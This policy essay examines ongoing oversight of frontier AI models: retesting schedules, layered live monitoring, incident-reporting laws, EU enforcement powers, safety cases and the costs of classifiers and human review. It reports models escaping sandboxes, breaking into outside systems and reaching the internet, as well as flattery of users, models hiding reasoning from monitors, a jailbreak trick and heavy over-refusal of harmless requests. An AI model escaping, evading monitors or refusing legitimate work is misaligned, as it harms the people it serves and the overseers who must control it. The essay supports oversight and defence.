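A test also needs people to carry it out, whereas a ban takes effect at midnight without any staff. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the US testing centre before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and the centre finished only three evaluations, the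 other two models could be released without one.

Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But Khan accepts there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its release. Either way, a backlog can reduce the coverage of AI testing, and an election blackout has no equivalent problem.

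### Was testing supposed to last?

Defenders of pre-deployment testing can argue that it has not eroded, because nobody designed it to cover a model's whole lifetime. If a test in March accurately measures the model at that time, it has served its purpose, even if the developer changes the model in May.

This view has plenty of support. The White House's fact sheet for the executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents early access as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and contains no promise that a tested model will stay safe. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that "deployment-triggered evaluations alone" may not show governments how capabilities change over time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes capability evaluations as valuable "point-in-time evidence"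 that cannot justify deployment without checks on the company and its procedures.

Some rules, such as the EU's code of practice, already combine testing with later duties. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to undergo an annual audit and explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if this calls for a new risk assessment.

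The objection is right about schemes like these, because a test before release hasn't failed just because it doesn't replace a later audit. The objection is wrong when a law or a public promise treats the test as if its protection lasted. A company or a court may then use the earlier result to excuse a later failure.

### When people rely on the test for too long

The best example is SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly that OpenAI supported. It would have freed a developer from liability for certain disasters it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if the developer followed its published safety protocol before releasing the model and published a report at release. These disasters had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, for instance through a biological weapon. The bill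 set no limit on how long after the release they could happen.

Suppose a company met these conditions in January and gave the model new tools in June, and the model helped someone cause such a disaster in October. The company could still rely on what it had done by January unless a court found it had been reckless. The protocol had to describe how the company would monitor a deployed model, but the immunity depended only on following the protocol "prior to the release".

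Two other provisions went further. A developer needed no protocol or report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, whatever the tests found.

The exception for recklessness would have limited the damage, since a company that ignored clear warnings after release might well have lost its protection. But a company that was merely careless in failing to test again would probably have kept it.

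Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In June the Illinois legislature sent the governor a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then OpenAI had opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability in its blueprint. That is compatible with supporting SB 3444 if "blanket" leaves room for conditional immunity. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) takes the firmer position that complying with a federal scheme should not by itself give a company immunity or even a presumption against liability.

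Officials have sometimes promised more than a test can show. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a possible process for releasing models after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). No test before release can prove that a model will be safe after its developer changes it. People in the technology industry and the White House resisted the idea, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts, and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing.

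A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, relied on the deployment date in another way. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and defined "development" as anything a developer did before deployment. If internal use didn't count as deployment, a state could have lost the power to regulate a model during the weeks when only staff were using it. This is weaker evidence than SB 3444, because the draft's rule depended on the deployment date and not on a test result.

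Researchers also tend to focus on the period leading up to deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on safety cases for AI alignment because it concentrates on the decision to deploy and gives little attention to the rest of a model's life. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise describes evaluation before deployment as the dominant approach.

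The clearest cases of relying too much on testing before release are bills and remarks that did not become law. They show that the temptation exists, but not that American or European law now treats such a test as lasting protection. "Erosion" therefore describes what happened to the Australian blackout, but "gap" is usually more accurate for AI.

### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson from elections is to measure coverage. Daily vote counts show fairly precisely how many voters Australia's blackout misses. An AI scheme's coverage is unknown until someone compares each model version's testing dates with the dates and amount of its use.

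The choice of trigger also matters in both fields. Britain's exit-poll ban adapts to early voting because it begins with the first vote, while Australia's advertising blackout begins on a Wednesday regardless of how many people have already voted. In AI, a test triggered only by public release will miss a model that is never publicly released. A trigger based on changes to the model can catch more models, but much depends on who decides which changes count. The EU's code leaves much of that judgement to developers, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria.

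People are likely to change when they act if they know a rule and gain by acting outside the period it covers. Parties advertise heavily just before an election silence period begins. Developers have similar opportunities. For example, they could describe a customer's early access as an evaluation, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's law counts as deployment. The election record is a reason to look for this behaviour among developers, but not evidence that any of them has done it.

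The argument for repealing election blackouts does not apply to AI testing. A blackout restricts everyone's speech even when it covers few voters, so the restriction remains as the benefit shrinks. An AI test that misses months of internal use can still find a dangerous fault before millions of people get the model. How long a test should last depends on how quickly testers can find faults and how soon the model changes, so the half-lives of political advertisements and the calculations about adding a day to a blackout do not help to set its length.

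## What forms of continuous AI oversight exist?

People keep using a model after pre-release testing ends, however long the testing lasts, and the developer usually keeps changing it. Developers can keep checking the model by retesting it, monitoring it in use, or revising the argument that it is safe. Governments can require reports and give officials powers that don't expire. Only some of these safeguards are continuous, and the others are a series of shorter windows.

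| Form | Trigger | Who acts | What they see | What they can stop | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat testing | A date, a new stage or a significant change | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Behaviour in tests | The next stage or update | No, a series of windows |
| Live monitoring | Activity by a monitored model | Software, then the developer's staff | Actions, written reasoning and internal activity | A task in progress | Yes, for the models and uses it reaches |
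| Periodic reports | Usually every three months | The developer | Officials see a summary of risks | Nothing directly | No, a series of windows |
| Incident reports | Discovery of an incident | The developer | Officials see a short description | Nothing directly | The duty is, but it follows the event |
| European Commission's powers | Missing information or a suspected serious risk | The Commission | Documents and the model itself | Supply of the model in the EU | The power is, but its use is occasional |
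| Updated safety case | New evidence | The developer | The argument and its evidence | Any use that depends on the argument | Only if new evidence keeps arriving |

### Testing again

OpenAI repeats its tests at each new stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists three stages: research, employee use and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a news summary of that document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether OpenAI's monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, it runs further tests and reviews alerts from internal use.

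These reviews begin earlier than a check tied to release, so they cover the weeks when only staff use a model. They can also delay a model. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it could not meet its safety standards in time. But employees may use a model for months while the company keeps changing it, and a review at the start of that period provides little information about later versions.

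The simplest alternative is to require reviews on a fixed schedule. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that SB 53 requires developers to review their published safety framework once a year and publish any changes within 30 days. Because this is a review of a document, a company could complete it without running any new tests.

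Outside testers can also test a model again after its release. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI tests leading models before and after deployment, though the later tests also depend on the developer's cooperation.

How much a calendar covers depends on how often the model changes. Suppose that important changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and that each one makes the earlier results out of date. If the developer tests every *T* days, the average share of time in which people are using a tested version is

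(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If an important change happens every 30 days on average, testing every 90 days gives 32 per cent coverage, testing every 30 days gives 63 per cent, and testing every week gives 89 per cent. This assumes that the tests take no time and that people use the model the same amount every day.

A developer that tested each important change before introducing it would have nearly full coverage with about 12 tests a year. Monthly testing takes the same number of tests but covers less than two-thirds of the time. Tying tests to changes is therefore much more efficient, as long as somebody recognises which changes are important.

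### Who decides that a change is significant?

The developer usually decides when a model needs to be reassessed. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU rules require reassessment when a model's capabilities change significantly, but the developer judges what counts as significant. Developers can also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, a phrase that appears in a legislative bill analysis. The law doesn't define it, but the largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This is better than leaving the decision unexplained, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. However, the penalty also gives the company a reason to write an undemanding framework.

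When a model improves in small steps, the version a company compares it with can matter more than the size of the change that triggers a retest. A company might retest a model after any update that raises its score on a hacking benchmark by at least 10 per cent, but release weekly updates that each raise the score by 2 per cent. If it compares each version with the one before, it will never retest, even though the score will have risen by 27 per cent after 12 weeks. Comparing each version with the last one tested would trigger a retest after five weeks.

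Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new full assessment when, since the last fully assessed model, "effective compute" had increased fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. An auditor with access to the company's records could check both numbers, but neither directly measures danger. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users was harmful but was not a large step in computing power, so a rule like this could easily have missed it.

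The criteria can also become outdated. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. A regulator could write the criteria instead, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, but it would have to update them at least as often, probably with less information about upcoming systems.

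### Monitoring models inside the company

Live monitoring comes closest to a continuous safeguard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can prevent harm by detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and other concerning behaviour, then triggering automated safeguards or human review. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and the text in which it plans them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

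OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers in the company's own system. First, activation probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A second AI model then acts as reviewer, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. Layers like these make it practical to check a great deal of activity, because the slower, more resource-intensive checks run only on what the lighter ones flag.

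In August the company was aiming for an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to Constantin. By November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, EconoTimes reports. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and someone ordered a halt immediately, stopping the model would account for only about 2 per cent of the delay. An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so speeding up detection would help much more than stopping the model faster.

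Some oversight responses are automatic. If a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system alerts security staff and pauses the work. The company also designed its shutdown system, Control Room, to stop output from its most capable research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. Otherwise, the models would keep running with nobody able to stop them.

In September the monitors detected a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. A check at release would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and says it fixed the gap.

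Ordinary use by employees can reveal other problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which a limited group of staff used a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. The worst behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also appeared only after staff began using it for real work. At both companies, continuous observation improved the next round of fixed tests.

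### Models that nobody is watching

Continuous monitoring can miss a model that the company hasn't connected to it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, but its descriptions of the scope don't quite match. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, said it now monitored all training runs. The more specific October account commits OpenAI to monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI said it monitored "most" internal and external uses, including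 every internal use that involves tools.

As the Hugging Face case made clear, a company that underestimates a model's capability may also place it below a capability threshold and leave it unmonitored. A rule that covered every model with access to tools would not depend on the company's estimate, but it would require monitoring many harmless models.

Outside checks are useful for the same reason. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished changes already under way.

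A monitoring system's coverage is the share of a company's AI activity that passes through it. This is easier to calculate than a blackout's coverage because the company's computers record the activity automatically. But only the company has the records, and it has to know about all its models to get the total right.

### Monitoring customers' use

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor how customers use it. It may block a request, suspend an account or just keep a record, as Anthropic did with the partners who used Mythos Preview. A record helps the developer investigate misuse and cut off access, but by then the model has already answered the harmful request.

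Developers can look for faults in the model as well as misuse by customers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model studies users' responses to find cases where the model they were using did something wrong. The method doesn't need a list of known faults, so it complements tests designed in advance well. It probably works best for faults that annoy people. Users who enjoy flattery have little reason to object to it, so flattery like ChatGPT's in April 2025 might be hard to detect this way.

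Monitoring customers means inspecting their conversations, which may contain medical questions or company secrets. Voters who mail their ballots early don't have to give up similar privacy. A developer can reduce the intrusion by having software do most of the reading and showing human reviewers only the conversations it flags, though customers may reasonably object to that too.

None of this works for models with published weights, because the developer can't see how people use their copies. Whoever runs a copy could monitor how it's used, but a criminal running one won't.

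### Reports every few months

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Mayer Brown's guide *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists these summaries among the law's four main duties, along with the safety framework, the report at release and incident reports.

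The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries in confidence, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

Officials can learn from a summary sent in April about a model that staff used in February, but too late to stop that use. The law also gives the Office no power to halt a model that worries it in May. The duty is best understood as periodic reporting on past use. That is still a large improvement on requiring a report only at release, because officials would then get no report on a model that the company never releases.

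The EU's code of practice places a broader duty on the company. It asks signatories to assess and mitigate serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted by Kwon and Casper) and to have a safety framework in place before a model goes on the market. The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A developer that takes the lifecycle duty seriously will check its models continuously, but officials see the results intermittently, mostly when the company sends or updates a report.

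### Deadlines after an incident

Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report includes the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

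The definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis says that amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so an agent that broke into a company's servers and injured nobody would often fall outside them. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

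New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of California's normal limit. The deadline takes effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper note that New York will also require large developers to register, so officials will know whom to expect reports from. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees who report safety problems.

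A short reporting deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had entered an outside system in January. Even if California's law had covered that intrusion, a report filed within 15 days of discovery would have arrived about seven months after the event. Better monitoring would have brought the report forward far more than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

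Companies may also be slow to tell the people affected. The Australian government says OpenAI did not tell it about a breach of the national health-care system until 84 days afterwards, Newsroom America reports.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' escapes from test environments. The suit alleges that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026) and making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI may dispute both the count and whether it had to disclose every case. If the figures are right, outsiders learned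 of only about a third of the incidents.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The report will give the public its first regular count of these incidents, limited to those that developers and others have reported. The Office may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

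### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a standing power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can use this power at any time after a model reaches the European market, whereas the American review closes after 30 days.

The Commission can ask a developer for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model, and the Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

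If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Apart from developers, it is the only body discussed here with a clear and permanent legal power to take a general-purpose model off a market. The power is weaker for models outside that market. Removing a model from sale does not affect a version that only the developer's staff use, or copies already downloaded.

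The Commission's power is continuous, but its oversight isn't, because it doesn't watch models as they work and its officials have to learn of a problem before they can act. Kwon and Casper identify the same difficulty in a proposed American law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Act would let regulators demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no clue if a company used a model only internally.

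Standing powers depend on other forms of oversight, because an incident report, a worried employee or a test by an outside group can give the Commission a reason to investigate. These powers may also influence developers it never investigates, since a company that knows officials can test its model next year has more reason to keep its records accurate and its safeguards working.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

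A safety case can bring all this evidence together. The developer states a claim, such as "our staff can use this model without a serious risk of sabotage", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine. These might include claims that the model lacks the skill to cause serious damage or that monitors would catch most attempts.

A safety case written for a release date is another time-windowed check. To keep it up to date, the developer has to decide in advance which events would require a review. In the sabotage example, these might include a jump in the model's hacking ability, an incident the monitors missed, or access to new company systems. When one occurs, staff recheck the claims it affects and restrict the model if the safety argument no longer holds.

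This method has an advantage over a rule based on changes to the model, because new evidence can emerge without any such change. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk because of its hacking incidents. A rule that required a new test only after an update would not have prompted anyone to reconsider a model already in use.

An outside exercise at Anthropic came close to testing part of a safety case. METR (2026) found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring and security, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses. This is how a safety case should be kept up to date, but METR examined only some of the systems, over three weeks, so the exercise was itself a time-windowed safeguard.

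The developer normally writes the safety case and decides whether new evidence damages it. This raises the same problem as deciding whether a change is "significant", with more room for judgement. Because the argument is written down, an outside reviewer can see which claim a new finding contradicts and ask why the conclusion stayed the same. A safety case has no legal force by itself, so any power to stop the model depends on the company's own rules or a regulator's powers.

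### Models that are harder to monitor

Several of these arrangements assume that a monitor can tell what a model is doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how that ability might decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on the institute's own tests, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

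Monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. As models become able to solve harder problems without writing their reasoning out, that text becomes less useful for monitoring. Monitors can also examine actions and internal activity, but AISI doesn't think these can fully replace readable reasoning yet.

The institute still considers monitoring useful. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The tests don't show how often models will escape notice in ordinary use, because they measured what models could do under particular conditions.

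Continuous monitoring can therefore erode much as a blackout does. A company could apply the same rule to every action of every model and still get less protection each year because the monitors can interpret less of the activity they record. A log showing that the monitors were switched on would not reveal this decline, whereas daily vote counts were enough to reveal the one in Australia's blackout.

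Somebody has to test the monitors regularly against new models. AISI did this during its pre-deployment testing, and before employees get access to a model, OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions. Testing before release is well suited to this because the developer can learn whether monitoring will work before having to rely on it.

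## What does continuous oversight of AI cost?

A developer pays for a pre-release test once per model, but pays for monitoring as long as people use the model. It also pays reviewers and loses sales if a release is late, though it may pass on some of these costs through higher prices. Customers lose privacy and have some requests wrongly refused, and taxpayers fund government testers. The best measurements are of computing costs and refusals.

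### Computing

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which uses classifiers (AI models trained to recognise harmful conversations) to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users typed and another to check the model's answer as it appeared. They generated training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden subjects, which gave the classifiers their name.

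They tested a practical version of the classifiers on chemical weapons, using it to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 14 per cent without them. From a random sample of real traffic, they estimated that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

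The second classifier in this design saw the answer without the question, so an attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer would look harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question. This used 50 per cent more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

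| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from using the stronger classifier on only a small part of the traffic. In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks every conversation, at about a third of the larger classifier's cost per conversation, and passes on about 10 per cent to the larger one. For every 100 conversations, the first stage costs as much as about 33 checks by the larger classifier, and the second stage costs as much as 10. The first stage accounts for about 77 per cent of the total cost, even though it uses the cheaper model.

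The final system replaces the first stage with an activation probe. The probe reuses internal activity that the protected model already produces, so it adds almost no computing. It passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1 per cent extra computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage depends on how much computing the protected model uses, and the same classifier would add about 5 per cent to a model that used a fifth as much.

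The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system. Those are too few weaknesses to show which system is safer.

Other safeguards can cost much more. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails (checks that developers add around a model), examined one called ECSO. ECSO calls the model up to four times per query, making the later calls only if an earlier check finds a problem. On the median model, it raised the token cost to about 1.4 times the unguarded level, with a typical range of 1.1 to 2.3 times. A query with ECSO still cost less than a tenth of a cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap older model.

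### Wrongly refused requests

Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude users to count unnecessary refusals. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rate depends heavily on what the constitution forbids, and a version with a different constitution wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues had a much larger sample. They ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been attempts to get dangerous information, so the refusal rate for harmless queries could be lower.

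Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, which is correct if measured from the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But the older pair of classifiers in the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, whose main advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

An average over all users also hides how unevenly refusals are spread. Most people never ask about toxins, but a biologist may ask about them every day. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, gave three Claude models a mix of toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences.

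| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 would have refused more than a third of the harmless requests from a researcher using it for this work, several hundred times the average rate for the classifiers. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins but made about a sixth as many false refusals, so much of this burden seems avoidable. The refusals in this study may come from the models' own training as well as from separate classifiers.

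A developer can also save on computing by refusing more requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* found that a guardrail called SAGE could be cheaper per query than ECSO on a Gemini model. A comparison of computing bills alone would therefore have favoured SAGE, but in that setting it refused 76 to 100 per cent of harmless requests.

### Human review

Anthropic's classifiers refuse automatically, so nobody has to read a conversation before the software blocks it. Other decisions need a person, such as whether to suspend a customer's account or whether an AI agent's odd behaviour was an accident. The time this takes each day is

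*N* × (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) × *t*

Here *N* is the number of interactions a day and *p* is the share that are harmful. The software flags a share *d* of the harmful interactions (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate), and *t* is the time a person spends on each flag.

Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Monitoring software catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, and each flag takes a person five minutes to review. Each day the software flags 90 of the 100 harmful interactions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them all takes about 841 hours, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

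The 90 real cases take up only seven and a half of those hours. The company would need one more reviewer if the amount of harm doubled, but 52 fewer if the false-alarm rate halved. False alarms outnumber real cases whenever *f* is larger than about *p* × *d*, which is nine in a million here. Even a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000 would produce slightly more false alarms than real cases.

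The company could reduce the work in several ways. It could review a random tenth of the flags. It could also run the flagged conversations through a second filter, which in this example keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Or it could skip the filters and read a random sample of all conversations.

| Illustrative method | Review time a day | Harmful interactions reviewed, out of 100 |
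|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 841 hours | 90 |
| Review a random 10% of flags | 84 hours | 9 |
| Apply a second filter, then review what remains | 48 hours | 81 |
| Review a random 0.1% of all interactions | 833 hours | 0.1 |

The second filter saves more time than sampling the flags and misses far fewer real cases. Sampling is still useful against people who keep trying. If reviewers read a random tenth of all flags, they have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one from someone who triggers 22. But an attacker who needs only one answer has a 90 per cent chance of escaping review even if the software flags the conversation.

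In this example, reading random conversations finds only about one harmful interaction every ten days and takes nearly as much labour as reviewing every flag. But it's the only method in the table that can reveal what the first filter misses, so a company could reasonably do a little of it.

The second filter works this well only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If both flag the same innocent chemistry questions, the second removes few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is a good reason to combine two different kinds of filter.

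Automated filters vary greatly in price. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study that sorted AI refusals by their reasons, put the cost of 1,000 classifications at about half a cent with a small classifier and about $10 with GPT-4o. At those prices, screening all 10 million interactions would cost about $50 a day with the small classifier or $100,000 with GPT-4o. Screening them all with the small classifier, then using GPT-4o only on the roughly 10,000 it flags, would cost about $150 a day. Prices have changed since 2024, and sorting refusals is a different task from detecting danger, so these figures show only the rough size of the price gap.

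Five minutes may be enough to review a short chat, but it is far too little to review hours of an AI agent's work on a company's servers. At 30 minutes a flag, reviewing every flag in the example would take more than 600 people, though there would probably be far fewer agent sessions than chats.

### Repeated tests

Testing an AI agent is expensive because the agent takes many steps, and each costs money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for such tests. Running nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model.

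However, a single run of each test isn't very reliable. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

These prices give a rough estimate of the cost of regular retesting. The coverage figures below were calculated earlier for a model with an important change every 30 days on average.

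| Retesting schedule | Coverage | Cost per model per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 32% | about $140,000 |
| Every 30 days | 63% | about $430,000 |
| Every week | 89% | about $1.9 million |
| Before each important change | nearly 100% | about $430,000 |

Moving from monthly to weekly tests would add 26 points of coverage for about $1.4 million a year, but this estimate is rough. The leaderboard measures general ability at tasks such as coding and using websites, while a test for dangerous capabilities may need specialists or secure computers. Many of the prices are for models that developers have since replaced. The software around a model also has a large effect on cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while one using GPT-5 cost $171 and succeeded 42 per cent.

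Some tests cost far more. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 published research papers, and one full run costs about $9,500, including grading. Eight runs would cost more than $75,000. A single pass of METR's test of AI research skills needs only $140 to $840 of computing. The main expense is people, because METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, of up to eight hours each, to compare with the agents' results.

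Shortening tests saves less computing for agents than for simpler models. On fixed-question benchmarks, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face suggests that evaluators publish their detailed results in a shared format, because companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly identical tests.

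A company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model can easily afford these sums, but university groups and small non-profits often can't. If regular retesting becomes normal without outside funding, developers will do most of it themselves, and few outsiders will be able to check their results.

### Fixed and growing costs

A test before release, such as the eight-run test at $36,000, costs the same however many people later use the model. Monitoring at 1 per cent of running costs would come to $10,000 a year for a model that costs $1 million a year to run, and $10 million a year for one that costs $1 billion.

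The growing cost of oversight is easier to afford when income from customers grows with it, as it usually does. The exception is internal use, where a company may run thousands of agents on its own research without earning anything directly from them. Those agents may also need closer monitoring because they can access the company's own systems.

Continuous monitoring has fixed costs too. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. At an illustrative $100 an hour, this testing would cost about $174,000, several times the cost of the eight-run test. The company has to repeat some of this work whenever it changes the classifiers or attackers invent new methods.

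### Government testers

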